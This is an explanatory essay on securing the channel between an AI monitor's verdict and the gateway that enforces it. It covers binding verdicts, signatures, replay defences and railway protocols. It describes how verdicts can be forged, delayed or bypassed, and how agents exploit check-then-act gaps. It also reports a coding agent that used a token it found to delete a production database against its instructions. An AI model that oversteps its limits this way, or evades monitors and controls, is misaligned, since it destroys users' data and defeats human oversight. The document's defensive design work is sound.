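# Protecting the channel between an AI monitor's verdict and its enforcement

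## The path from a verdict to its effect

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, changing a record or sending a message, and other software carries them out. An organisation can add a monitor, which is a program or person that judges each action, or a stretch of behaviour, and produces a verdict such as allow, block, pause or alert. The verdict has no effect until another component, the enforcement point, lets the action happen or stops it. The verdict path consists of the enforcement point and the messages, queues, settings and often people that connect the monitor to it.

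A correct verdict can fail to have its intended effect if software alters it, a network delays it, a gateway applies it to the wrong action, or a busy administrator ignores it. Systems much older than AI agents have the same problem. A train driver may pass a red signal if the display in the cab shows green, and a cash machine that has lost its connection may pay out a withdrawal that the bank has refused. Protecting the path from verdict to effect is therefore a separate job from improving the monitor's judgement.

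### A change to a production database

Suppose an online ticket seller uses an agent to remove test accounts that developers left in the production database, the live database of real customers and their orders. The agent acts through tool calls, each of which names a tool and gives it arguments. In this case, the tool is "run SQL" (SQL is the standard database language), and the arguments are the name of the database and a statement that deletes every account marked "test". When the agent makes the call, 212 accounts are marked this way. The request then goes through six steps.

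1. The monitored agent sends the call to a gateway in front of the database. Only the gateway holds the database password, which makes it the enforcement point.
2. The gateway holds the call, gives it a number and sends the monitor a description: who is asking, which tool, which arguments, which database.
3. The monitor judges the description and produces a verdict.
4. The verdict travels back, perhaps through a message queue, perhaps by way of an administrator's screen if the monitor wants a person to decide.
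5. The gateway matches the verdict to the waiting call and consults its settings, which fix what each verdict means and what happens if none arrives.
6. The gateway runs the statement or refuses it, and a log receives the verdict and, in a good design, the outcome.

Working systems have more parts than this sketch. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes the decision service of Oathpost, a product that checks agents' tool calls. Before it answers, the service confirms that it has the current version of the rules, reads counters of recent calls from one store, looks up the tool in a database, evaluates the rules in two separate engines that must agree, checks for emergency stops and human approvals, and saves a record. For an agent under the strictest settings, a failure at any of these steps produces an error message and no verdict. The library on the agent's side waits two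 seconds for the reply. A problem with any of these dependencies can therefore keep a sound policy from taking effect.

### Decision point and enforcement point

Access control, which governs who may use what, has standard names for the two ends of the path. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines them in Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), a guide to networks that do not trust users or devices based on location alone. A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point opens, watches and closes the connection to the resource. Some of this vocabulary comes from XACML, an older industry standard for access rules.

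The split lets an organisation keep its rules in one place and enforce them in many, but it requires a message between the two points, which somebody has to protect. NIST also divides the decision point into two parts. A policy engine makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator carries it out by sending commands to the enforcement point, including the command to shut a connection when the engine withdraws an earlier approval. In the ticket company's case, the monitor is the policy engine and the gateway is the enforcement point. Sketches of AI monitoring tend to leave out the administrator, where many verdict-path failures would occur. NIST warns that a compromised administrator could open access that the policy would have refused, without any change to the engine's rules.

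The NIST guide also requires decisions and commands to travel on a control plane, a network logically separate from the one that carries ordinary work, so that the systems under control cannot reach it directly. It further requires every route to a resource to pass through an enforcement point, a rule that security engineers call complete mediation.

The guide grants access by session, which is too coarse for the database example, since one approved connection could carry a harmless query and then a mass deletion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) moves the enforcement point to the individual tool call, so that a company can stop an agent with lawful access to data from placing an order or moving funds. It also adds a third decision, review, which sends a lawful but consequential action to a person. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani,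 Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) also place enforcement at the tool call. They do not count a system prompt that forbids deletions as an enforcement point, because the model that reads the rule also proposes the action. Enforcement requires an independent control that can refuse the call.

### Waiting for the verdict, or acting on it afterwards

In the six steps above, the gateway holds the statement until a verdict arrives, and a "block" means the statement never runs. In the other common arrangement, the gateway runs the statement at once and sends the monitor a copy. The verdict arrives afterwards and triggers either a stop, such as closing the agent's connection, or an alert to a person.

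Waiting for a verdict delays work and makes all of it depend on the monitor being reachable. The delay can be short when the monitor is a set of fixed rules. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) measured median delays between 39.5 and 91.8 milliseconds on one laptop, depending on where in the system the check took place. A language model reading a long history or a person reading a screen needs far longer, which is why judging actions after they happen is appealing.

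A later verdict can prevent harm only under a condition that is easy to write down:

time to judge + time to deliver the verdict + time to stop the action < time until the harm is irreversible

A database can delete 212 rows in a fraction of a second. An administrator who receives an alert cannot act in time to stop the deletion, but may be able to protect the next table. Surapani and colleagues similarly conclude that monitoring after execution supports audits but cannot prevent irreversible side effects.

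A deletion in April 2026 shows how much the time available to undo an action matters. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that a coding agent erased the production database of PocketOS, a maker of software for car rental firms, in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage. The agent had reportedly been told not to take destructive actions without permission. Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway, explains that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but deletions made through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes. With that delay, even a slow verdict from a human monitor would arrive in time to change the result.

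Most organisations can use different arrangements for different actions. Surapani and colleagues propose sorting actions by risk: low-risk reads go ahead under narrow permissions and are logged, medium-risk operations wait for an automatic check, and deletions, payments and messages to outsiders wait for a person's approval. Under this scheme, the ticket company's agent could read account records without waiting but would need a person's approval to delete any.

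### What the path has to guarantee

Seven properties separate a verdict that works from one that merely exists. In each row of the table the monitor has judged correctly.

| Property of the verdict | Requirement | How the database change still goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | It comes from the monitor. | The monitor blocks the deletion. Another program sends "allow" in the monitor's name, and the gateway believes it. |
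| Unaltered | It arrives as the monitor sent it. | The monitor answers "allow, up to 212 rows". A service that converts the message drops the limit, and the statement deletes more. |
| Fresh | It answers the present request. | The monitor allowed the same clean-up last week and blocks it today. The gateway accepts a stored copy of last week's "allow". |
| Bound to the right action | It applies only to what the monitor judged. | Two calls are waiting. The gateway attaches the "allow" for a harmless query to the deletion. |
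| Delivered in time | It arrives while it can still change the result. | The "block" takes four seconds. The gateway waits two and then runs the statement, as its settings tell it to. |
| Carried out | The enforcement point does what the verdict requires. | The "block" arrives, but the gateway is still in a trial mode that logs verdicts and lets every call through. |
| Recorded | A lasting record shows the verdict and the outcome. | The gateway refuses the deletion, but a full disk loses the entry. Nobody learns that the agent tried. |

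The properties are largely independent. An authenticated "block" is useless if it arrives late or if the gateway ignores it. The trial mode in the table is an ordinary product feature. Oathpost calls its version observe mode, and operators use it to introduce a policy without interrupting work. If an agent is left in observe mode by mistake, the log will contain correct refusals, but the refused actions will all have taken place.

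Shaw measured some of these failures in two studies. In the record-keeping study, Shaw deliberately broke Oathpost's supporting services in 13 ways over 70 runs and followed 155,946 requests. In 4,548 cases, 3.6% of all decisions, the verdict reached the client after its two-second deadline. Another 287 requests got no answer, although the log held a verdict for them. Such a log lists the monitor's decisions, which may differ from what the agent did. If an agent is set to refuse any call without a verdict, the error is on the safe side, because the log shows an approved action that never ran.

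The other study sent the same test cases through four places where Oathpost can intercept a call: a wrapper inside the agent's program, a gateway in front of a tool server, a proxy on the network, and a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. In 1,865 comparisons per run, Shaw found the same decisions, reasons and records as on the reference route, apart from one defect. In five generated cases with extremely large whole numbers, the hook could not convert the number and never queried the decision service. Sessions with strict settings refused the call but kept no record of a decision. Sessions with permissive settings did not stop the call and only increased a counter of missing evidence. The policy was right and the decision service would have applied it correctly, so the fix belongs in the hook, which should refuse any call it cannot translate and log the refusal.

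Both studies cover a single product, which its builder tested under artificial faults. They show that verdicts can be late, missing or bypassed in a carefully designed system, but they don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

### What hashes, MACs and signatures prove

Cryptography offers direct help with forged and altered verdicts, and some help with stale and misdirected ones. Three tools do most of the work.

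A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts that share a fingerprint. If the monitor includes the hash of the SQL statement in its verdict, the gateway can hash the statement it is about to run and compare the two. A match shows, for all practical purposes, that the statements are identical. It does not show who produced the hash, because computing one takes no secret, so anyone who can replace the verdict can also replace the hash. Even an extra space changes the fingerprint, so both sides need to write the data in the same fixed format.

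A message authentication code, or MAC, uses a secret key *k* shared by the monitor and the gateway. The monitor computes a tag from the key and the message, *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*), and sends *m* and *t* together. The gateway recomputes the tag with its own copy of the key. If the tags match, someone who holds the key made the tag, and the message has not changed since. The gateway also holds the key, so if customers' accounts disappear and its log contains an "allow" with a valid tag, the tag doesn't show whether the monitor sent that verdict or someone with access to the gateway wrote it afterward.

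Digital signatures remove that ambiguity with a pair of keys. The monitor signs each verdict with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. The gateway can verify verdicts without being able to forge them, and an outside investigator can verify them later. The organisation still has to make sure that the public key belongs to the monitor and that nobody has copied the private key.

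Surapani and colleagues note that cryptography can reliably establish that the holder of a key signed a message, but not that a person understood and intended the particular effect. If an administrator approves "clean up the test accounts" and the agent turns this into a statement that also matches real customers, the signature on the approval stays valid. They argue that closing this gap takes either a person who sees the consequential action itself or a formal demonstration that the action falls within the original instruction, and that more cryptography will not close it.

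A tag or signature authenticates only what the message contains. A signed message containing only the word "allow" proves that the monitor once allowed something. To show that the verdict is recent and applies to a particular deletion, the signed text has to include the request's number, a time limit and a description or hash of the deletion statement, and the gateway has to check all of them. Tags and signatures can't ensure that the message arrives or that the gateway obeys it.

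### Who may interfere

Accident is the first of four sources of interference. Disks fill up, programmers mishandle unusual numbers, and administrators change the wrong setting. NIST's list of threats to the decision process includes mistaken rule changes and a cloud provider accidentally taking the decision service offline. A MAC will detect a message garbled by a faulty cable, but it won't detect an error caused by a bug in the program that holds the key, because that program will put a valid tag on the wrong content.

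MACs and signatures are most useful against an outside attacker who may try to forge, change or replay verdicts. They don't stop an attacker from delaying every verdict by flooding the decision service or blocking traffic to it. The gateway's settings then determine whether it blocks actions until verdicts arrive, which halts the company's work, or lets them through unchecked. NIST recommends running enforcement from several locations, but acknowledges that this reduces the risk without eliminating it.

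A privileged employee has less need to forge anything. An employee who can edit the gateway's configuration can switch it to trial mode, and later verdicts will still be genuine, unaltered and on time, but the gateway will not enforce them. Surapani and colleagues include a less conspicuous case in their threat model, an insider who issues credentials that are far too broad. NIST's remedy for changes to the decision point is to log and audit every change, which helps only if the employee cannot also edit the log.

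The monitored agent is the least familiar source. It writes the requests that the path carries, it works at machine speed, and it may find credentials that let it reach other parts of the system. It need not be hostile. A sentence hidden in a web page can redirect it, or it may take a shortcut to finish its task, as the PocketOS agent did when it found a long-lived access token on disk and used it. Surapani and colleagues assume that language models are unreliable judges of their own authority, not that they are malicious, so a model's output can be an input to the decision but never the decision itself. The risk grows when agents help run the security system. NIST noted in 2020 that a software agent may need only a simple access key for administrative work that would require a human to pass several checks, and that an attacker might trick such an agent into using its access for the attacker.

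These sources can combine. A programmer introduced the defect in Oathpost's hook by accident, but the number that triggered it was an argument, which the agent chooses. An agent that tries many variations of a call may find such a gap without looking for one, so a designer cannot dismiss an accidental gap as too unlikely to matter.

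## Tying the verdict to the exact action that was judged

The ticket company's monitor allows a statement that deletes every account marked "test". At that moment, 212 accounts carry the mark. If a faulty import job then marks 3,000 real customers' accounts the same way and the gateway runs the statement a minute later, it deletes 3,212 accounts, even though the verdict is genuine and recent and the statement is unchanged. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) failure: a system checks a condition, then acts on the result after the condition has changed.

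Programmers have long known this problem from file systems. A program checks that a user may write to the file called "report" and then opens "report", but by then the name refers to a different file. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) describes the usual remedies. The program can use a direct reference to the file instead of its name, check and open the file in a single operation, or at least move the check as close as possible to the use.

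The same remedies help with verdicts. Binding a verdict means tying it to the exact action, arguments and state that the monitor judged, so that changing any of them invalidates the verdict.

### Agents that act on old information

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined how often ordinary agent tasks contain such a gap. They took 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, keeping those that need at least two tool calls and do not test injected instructions. They read the correct sequence of calls for each task and found that in 56 of the 66, a later call relies on something that an earlier call read, such as a calendar or an inbox, staying the same. This hand-labelled count measures how many tasks contain the gap, not how many lead to harm. It is high because most office work consists of reading something and then acting on it.

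They then tried three defences, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent's model. The first rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later, which lowered the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The second, an automatic detector, did little better. GPT-4o read the tools' descriptions and marked pairs of calls that could be a check followed by a use, and a simple program halted the agent before it completed such a pair. The detector found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those in the agent's plans, because a tool's description does not show what the user wants from the call. The third defence, fusing risky pairs into single tools, had the clearest effect. It removed the model's reasoning step between the two calls, and in the messaging tasks the average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

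With all three defences, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the gap shrank by 95%, from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. The paper does not explain why only 12% of runs count as vulnerable when its hand labels mark 55 of 66 plans as vulnerable. A detector that finds 14% of those 55 plans would flag about eight, which is 12% of 66, so the figures may include only what the detector found. If so, the improvement is about three tasks, and most of the openings remain. Fusing two calls removes the pause in which a monitor could judge what the first call returned, so a company that does this has to have the monitor judge the pair as one action.

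Jiang and colleagues studied a shorter interval, the seconds between when an agent looks at a web page and when it clicks. They ran 10 open-source browser agents through 14 cases, nine on pages they built and five on live sites such as eBay and Google Sheets. In one case, the user tells the agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs $600 or less. The page shows $500 when the agent looks, but the price rises to $700 before the agent clicks. In other cases, a pop-up covers the button the agent has chosen, or a one-time password expires.

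All 10 agents failed every case in which a value changed or a time limit ran out. Seven also clicked on the wrong thing whenever the layout shifted. The other three select a page element by its identity rather than its screen position, so if the element disappears, the click usually fails instead of landing on whatever replaced it. Some failures are less serious than others. In two of the live-site cases, the agent only has to report a share or Bitcoin price, so a failure means the answer is slightly out of date.

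The same researchers tested a defence on a sample agent from OpenAI, checking for page changes immediately before each click. While the model plans, a small program in the browser records changes to the page's content and layout. If it has recorded any by the time the model is ready to click, it cancels the click and alerts the user. The share of cases that went wrong fell from 100% to zero over 10 runs of each, and the check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. A warning in the agent's instructions to watch for page changes made no measurable difference.

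About 0.13 seconds still separate the last check from the click. Jiang and colleagues estimate the remaining risk with a simple model. If planning takes between *a* and *b* seconds, with every value equally likely, and the leftover gap lasts *w* seconds, then a page change at a chosen moment falls into the gap with a probability of at most

*w* / (*b* − *a*)

Planning took roughly 10 to 15 seconds in this setting, a range of 5 seconds, which gives 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. Real planning times have no firm limits, so the formula is only a guide. In two stress tests of 1,000 trials each, the change hit the gap twice in one and three times in the other. Even at those rates of 0.2% and 0.3%, the owner of a hostile page gets another chance with every visitor.

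Browsers offer no way to check a page and click on it in one indivisible step. Jiang and colleagues propose that browser makers add one. The agent would submit its click with a hash of the relevant parts of the page, and the browser would carry out the click only if the hash still matched.

### Building a bound verdict

The ticket company does not have to wait for browser makers, because its gateway controls the only route to the database. A bound verdict for the clean-up could work as follows.

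1. The gateway writes the agent's request in one standard form, with a fixed order of fields, one text encoding and one way of writing numbers. It refuses any request that it cannot express exactly, such as one with the oversized numbers that defeated Oathpost's hook.
2. The gateway adds the facts that determine what the statement will do. Here these are the permanent identifier of the production database and a sorted list of the 212 account numbers that carry the mark.
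3. The monitor reads all of this and judges it. It then computes a hash from the text it has read: *h* = H(tool, database, statement, account list).
4. The monitor writes the verdict as "allow, *h*, expires 14:10, number 83021" and signs it.
5. Just before it acts, the gateway builds the standard form again, from the statement it is about to run and a new query for the marked accounts, and hashes the result.
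6. The gateway runs the statement only if the signature is valid, the two hashes match, the time is before 14:10 and it has never accepted number 83021 before. It then records the number as used.

If the import job marks 3,000 customers in the meantime, the new list has 3,212 entries, the hashes differ, and the gateway requests a new verdict. The signature, expiry time and number also protect the message on its way from the monitor, but only the hash ties the verdict to this deletion.

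A small gap remains between the new query and the deletion, like the 0.13 seconds in the browser. A database can close it by letting the gateway group the query and the deletion into one transaction. Under the strictest setting, called serializable, the result has to be the same as if all transactions had run one after another. The import then takes effect either before the gateway's query, so the hashes differ, or after the deletion, so the 3,000 customers keep their accounts.

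How much the gateway notices depends on what went into the hash.

| What changes after the verdict | Does the gateway notice? |
|---|---|
| The agent drops the condition, so that the statement deletes every account. | Yes, because the hash covers the statement. |
| A program attaches the verdict to a different call. | Yes, because the other call has a different hash. |
| The agent sends the same clean-up again an hour later. | Yes, because the verdict has expired and the gateway has used its number. |
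| An import job marks more accounts. | Only if the hash covers the account list. |
| An administrator points the name "main" at another database. | Only if the hash covers the permanent identifier. |
| A customer takes over one of the 212 accounts and buys a ticket. | Only if the hash covers the accounts' contents as well as their numbers. |
| A new database rule makes each deletion remove the account's orders too. | Only if the hash covers the database's rules. |
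| A colleague edits a file that the command reads. | Only if the hash covers the file's contents. |

The file in the last row is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent asks to run the command "apply cleanup.sql". The monitor opens the file, finds a harmless deletion and allows the command, and then the colleague edits the file. The command is still "apply cleanup.sql", so its hash still matches. The gateway therefore has to include a hash of the file's contents and run the exact copy it hashed. Opening the file by name again would bring back the old file-system problem. If a script loads other scripts or downloads a package, the gateway has to do the same for each of them.

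Nobody can hash everything that might matter, and hashing too much can void a verdict that still holds. If the verdict covered the entire database, every ticket sale would void it. Jiang and colleagues had this problem with their page monitor, which ignores a new background colour but may still cancel a click because an advertisement refreshed. The designer has to decide which facts would have changed the verdict, and that requires knowledge of the task, which cryptography does not provide.

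### Payment codes

European payment law requires a form of binding. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), strong customer authentication requires at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and possession of a phone, which together produce an authentication code that the bank may accept only once. For an online payment, the code must also be specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates it, a requirement known as dynamic linking. The regulation does not prescribe a technique, and the European Banking Authority has confirmed that the customer's own device need not compute the code.

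Two arguments are enough here because the amount and the payee determine nearly everything a payment does. No similarly short list of arguments determines what a database statement does. Even for payments, the code does not cover the customer's reason for paying, so a customer tricked into paying a false invoice still gets a valid code.

Unlike the six steps above, the regulation requires banks to protect both the information the payer sees and the amount and payee in the message through every phase of the authentication.

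### Signed checks on software

Software companies bind verdicts to programs before release. The format in *Verification summary*, part of the SLSA framework for securing software production, lets one party check a program and others rely on the result. The signed summary contains a hash of the program, the address where users will find it, the verifier's name, the policy the verifier applied, and the result, "PASSED" or "FAILED".

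Before relying on a summary, the recipient has to check the signature against keys it already trusts, compare the hash with the program it holds, and confirm that this verifier may use this key. It also has to confirm that the address is the expected one, because otherwise someone could present a genuine approval for a test tool as approval to install the same tool on the payment server. SLSA also recommends including a hash of the policy. Adding one to the ticket company's verdict would let an investigator establish which version of the rules the monitor applied at 14:00. SLSA warns that none of this protects against a compromised verifier.

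Google's Binary Authorization enforces such verdicts when a customer deploys software. Google Cloud says the signed record contains the location and hash of a container image, a package holding a program and the files it needs. If the customer's policy requires a signature and the image has no valid one, the service blocks the deployment and logs the reason.

Exempting an image by label brings back the weakness of names. According to Google Cloud's *Key concepts*, an operator can exempt an image by its hash or by a label such as "latest". If the label later moves to a different image, the exemption moves with it, which can't happen with a hash. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* also describes an emergency flag that lets an operator release an image that violates the policy. The release is recorded in the audit log.

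Binding works better for software than for most agent actions because an image doesn't change, so the company runs the same program that the verifier checked. The verdict can still become outdated, for instance if a researcher finds a flaw in a component a month later. SLSA's required checks don't include an expiry date. Google offers a separate service that periodically rechecks images in use and logs those that no longer meet the policy.

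### Confirmations in the agent's own window

Many agents ask their users for permission in the chat window, with questions such as "Delete 212 accounts?" *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. According to its IETF page, a working group adopted the draft and replaced it with the AIMS draft, which keeps the rule.

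Under this rule, the agent has to turn the user's "yes" into a grant from an authorization server. This is a separate service that identifies the user, obtains the approval and issues a token that the enforcement point can verify. The server might send a notification to the user's phone, for example, so that the user can answer outside the agent's window. The agent's software controls that window, so a defect or a manipulated agent could display one action and request another, or record a click that never happened.

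A grant from the right server can still be too broad. A grant that says "may delete accounts" would satisfy the rule on confirmations without mentioning the 212 accounts. Kasselman and colleagues describe transaction tokens, which are short-lived and become useless if someone changes a detail such as the amount. However, they recommend these tokens for traffic between the parts of a service, not for a user's approval. They also acknowledge that their suggested approval protocol fits poorly with confirmations in the middle of a task.

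Another draft, the IETF's *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), comes closer to a bound verdict. The agent sends the authorization server a structured description of the operation, and the user confirms that description. Both drafts are proposals, whereas banks and software companies already use rules and products of this kind.

### What the signers saw at Bybit

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, including 401,347 units of ether. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The money was in a wallet that released funds only after at least three people had signed. They signed through Safe{Wallet}, a widely used product for joint approvals.

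The attackers had compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, the product's maker, and changed the code of its web interface. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* recounts that Bybit's employees thought they were approving a routine transfer and saw the intended destination on the screen. The altered code acted only on certain Bybit wallets, so Safe's other customers saw nothing unusual. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, the interface sent data that differed from what it displayed to the signers' Ledger devices, which hold the signing keys. The three signatures authorised replacing the program that governs the wallet with one that let the attackers empty it. CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reports that Safe and the security firms investigating for Bybit both traced the attack to the developer's computer.

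Every signature was valid and matched the transaction that ran, so a check at the enforcement point would have found nothing wrong. The substitution happened earlier, when the signers' devices received data that differed from what the screen showed. Three signers offered little more protection than one, because all of them relied on the same interface.

To fix this, signers need a second view that does not depend on that interface. The signing device, or a separate program on another machine, can decode the data it is about to sign and show the destination and effect in plain words. If the device or program can show only a fingerprint, the signer needs a trustworthy fingerprint of the intended transaction to compare it with. The European rule on protecting what the payer sees addresses the same danger.

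This is also why the monitor computes the hash itself in step 3. If it read a description from one program and signed a hash supplied by another, it could approve a harmless query but sign a deletion. When an administrator decides, the gateway should produce the on-screen text from the same standard form that it hashes, and the agent should not be able to change that screen.

### How much one approval should cover

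Binding approvals narrowly gives people more decisions to make. An administrator who has to approve each of the 212 deletions separately will probably stop reading long before the end, which would make the later approvals nearly worthless even though each is bound to an exact action. The same can happen if harmless changes keep voiding an approval and the administrator has to review the request repeatedly. For these reasons, Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues for letting a person approve a limited batch, but does not measure how quickly attention declines.

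The European payment rules make similar exceptions. A bank may skip strong authentication for payments to recipients on a list the customer has already approved, and for later payments in a series with the same amount and recipient. The bank may also skip it for remote payments of up to €30, provided that such payments since the last strong authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

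One code can cover a batch of transfers if it is specific to the total amount and the specified payees. Read literally, that clause does not require the code to fix how much each payee gets. A single batch may contain thousands of different account numbers, a concern raised in a question published by the European Banking Authority. Hashing a file that long is easy and would also fix each payee's share, but no one will read thousands of entries carefully.

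For the ticket company, a sound batch approval would permit only the deletion of a closed list of 212 accounts from one database, once, within ten minutes. The gateway could then delete the accounts in one statement or in twenty, checking each account against the list. The list has to be closed because if the administrator approved "all test accounts", the approval would also cover the 3,000 customers whom the import job mistakenly marked as test accounts.

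A batch also lets the administrator see the total. When 212 deletions are approved separately, each looks trivial and nobody decides whether 212 is too many. Surapani and colleagues count aggregation bounds (limits on what individually permitted actions may add up to) among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. The screen can also put doubtful cases first, such as "test" accounts with a recent purchase. Reviewing that ordered list carefully once is likely to catch more mistakes than quickly approving each deletion separately.

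The drawback is that one mistaken approval can now wrongly delete up to 212 accounts. The company can therefore set the size of a batch by how easily it can reverse the action. Several hundred deletions may be acceptable if the database keeps deleted accounts for 48 hours, while a large refund to an outside bank account should have its own decision.

Fatigue affects the administrator but not an automatic monitor, so the gateway can require a new, narrowly bound verdict from the monitor for every statement in the batch. The administrator's single approval then sets the outer limit, and the gateway refuses anything beyond it even if the monitor allows it.

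## Sending the verdict so that forgeries and replays are rejected

A gateway that asks for a new verdict on every statement depends on a stream of short messages from the monitor. Railways and factories have long sent similar messages, such as commands to clear a signal or stop a motor, over networks not designed for safety. Their engineers have worked out which faults can affect a message and how to detect each one, and most of that work applies to verdicts.

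### Seven faults and what detects them

The European railway standard EN 50159 covers messages between pieces of safety equipment. The 2010 edition (NEN, 2010) lists causes of message errors ranging from broken wires, lightning and maintenance mistakes to wire-tapping and unauthorised software changes. Every cause reaches the receiver as one or more of seven message errors, so a designer must show that one or more defences cover each error but does not have to foresee every cause.

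IEC 61784-3 (IEC, 2021), the counterpart for industrial networks, has a similar list of defences. It also includes an eighth error, delivering a message to the wrong recipient (Srinivasan, Srinivasan et al., *Estimating Residual Error Probability of Data Communication in Safety Critical Systems*, 2021). The table combines the two standards and applies them to verdicts.

| Fault | What it does to a verdict | What detects it |
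|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Interference changes "block" into "allow". | A check code or a MAC |
| Repetition | A queue delivers yesterday's "allow" again. | A sequence number or time stamp |
| Loss | The "block" disappears. | A missing acknowledgement, an expired time limit, or a gap in the sequence numbers when the next message arrives |
| Insertion | A verdict meant for another gateway turns up in the queue. | A sequence number, or the identities of sender and receiver |
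| Wrong order | The monitor replaces an "allow" with a "block", but the "allow" arrives last. | A sequence number or time stamp |
| Delay | The verdict arrives after the situation has changed. | A time stamp or time limit |
| False sender | Another program poses as the monitor. | An exchange that proves identity and, against deliberate forgery, a MAC or signature |

These defences depend on one another. A check code cannot detect a repeated message, because the message is intact. A sequence number can, but interference can damage the number too, so the check code has to cover it. If the monitor sends "block" and receives no acknowledgement, something went wrong, but somebody still has to decide whether the monitor should resend the verdict or raise an alarm.

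### Trusting nothing between the endpoints

A black channel is a network that nobody has designed or tested to safety standards. The two endpoints assume that everything between them, including cables, switches, radio links and ordinary software, may do anything to a message, so they carry out all the checks themselves. The OPC Foundation, an industry body that publishes the OPC UA Safety protocol, says the practical benefit is that only the safety functions at the endpoints need a safety assessment.

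NEN does not let safety equipment rely on an ordinary network's own check codes. A faulty switch can damage a message in its memory and then attach a valid network code to the damaged version. So the endpoints need a second, different code, which the sender calculates before the message enters the network.

PROFIsafe, a protocol that connects safety controllers with devices such as motor drives and laser scanners, works this way. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016) describes the exchange, which is outlined below.

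1. An engineer gives the connection a codename, unique in the network, and a time limit in milliseconds. The device compares the codename with a value set on the device itself, for example with a small switch.
2. The controller and the device each start a generator that produces the same series of 32-bit "monitoring numbers". The codename determines where the series starts.
3. The sender puts together the safety data (in a factory, usually no more than 12 or 13 bytes), one byte of status information and a 32-bit check code. It calculates the code from the message and the current monitoring number, but does not send the number.
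4. The ordinary network carries this package inside one of its own messages, next to traffic that has nothing to do with safety.
5. The receiver calculates the code again, using its own copy of the monitoring number. If the message is damaged, old, out of order or from another connection, the codes should not match.
6. If they match, the receiver restarts its timer and replies. If they do not, or if the timer runs out, it switches to preset safe values, usually all zeros, which cut the power to a motor. A person normally has to confirm before work resumes.

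One short code therefore checks the content, order and connection together. PROFIsafe's designers chose 32-bit numbers to tell new messages from old ones because switches can store a message and release it much later. If networks delivered every message immediately, a single alternating bit would be enough. The protocol protects only messages, and PROFIBUS & PROFINET International warns that adding it to an ordinary device does not make that device safe.

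PROFIsafe suits machines that exchange messages all the time. OPC UA Safety is closer to what a monitor needs, because a monitor sends a verdict only when the agent is about to act. In OPC UA Safety, the receiver begins each exchange by sending a request with a new number and starting its own clock. It accepts only a reply that carries the same number. The receiver does all the checking with that one clock, so the two sides don't need synchronized clocks.

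The ticket company can use the same idea to fix a weakness in its list of used numbers. NEN requires designers to plan for what happens to sequence numbers after a restart. If the gateway crashes at 14:05 and loses its list, it will accept verdict 83021 a second time until the verdict expires at 14:10. To prevent this, the gateway could save each number to disk before acting on the verdict. Alternatively, it could generate a long random number for each request and require the monitor to include that number in the text it signs. No requests are waiting after a crash, so the gateway would reject an old verdict because its random number wouldn't match any request.

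### How often a damaged message gets through

Most check codes in these protocols are cyclic redundancy checks (CRCs). The sender treats the message as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed divisor under special rules, and attaches the remainder. Different messages can share a remainder. Srinivasan and colleagues at Intel show that the eight-byte messages "plumless" and "buckeroo" have the same 32-bit CRC, although 22 of their 64 bits differ.

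To estimate how often such a coincidence hides a real error, suppose that each of the *n* bits in a message flips with probability *p*, independently of the others. A CRC of *r* bits catches every error that flips fewer than *d* bits. If the designer has chosen the divisor well, only about one in 2ʳ of the larger errors escapes. Srinivasan and colleagues use this formula for the chance that a message arrives damaged and still passes:

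*R* = (1 / 2ʳ) × Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with *k* running from *d* to *n*

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* bits flip. With *v* messages an hour and *m* receivers, the residual error rate, which is the number of undetected errors per hour, is

λ = *R* × *v* × *m*

Their example is an on-chip link that carries a 1,024-byte message every 10 milliseconds, or 360,000 messages an hour. They take *p* as 1.76 × 10⁻¹⁰, which gives an *R* of about 1.2 × 10⁻²⁸ and, for one receiver, a λ of about 4.2 × 10⁻²³ per hour. They describe their failure rates as illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If the smallest error that can escape detection flips three bits, a tenfold increase in *p* raises λ a thousandfold.

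According to NEN, there is reason to distrust such tiny figures because the network's own checks usually remove simple random errors, so errors that reach the safety code have usually damaged many bits at once. The standard recommends assuming the worst result for any *p* up to one half.

The OPC Foundation calculates its figures in this more cautious way. For every message length it permits, the chance that a damaged message passes the CRC is at most 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is a little less than twice the chance for random data, 1 in 2³² or 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The calculation also depends on the number of damaged messages per hour, which the protocol limits by making the receiver switch to safe values and wait for a person if a second error follows the previous one too soon.

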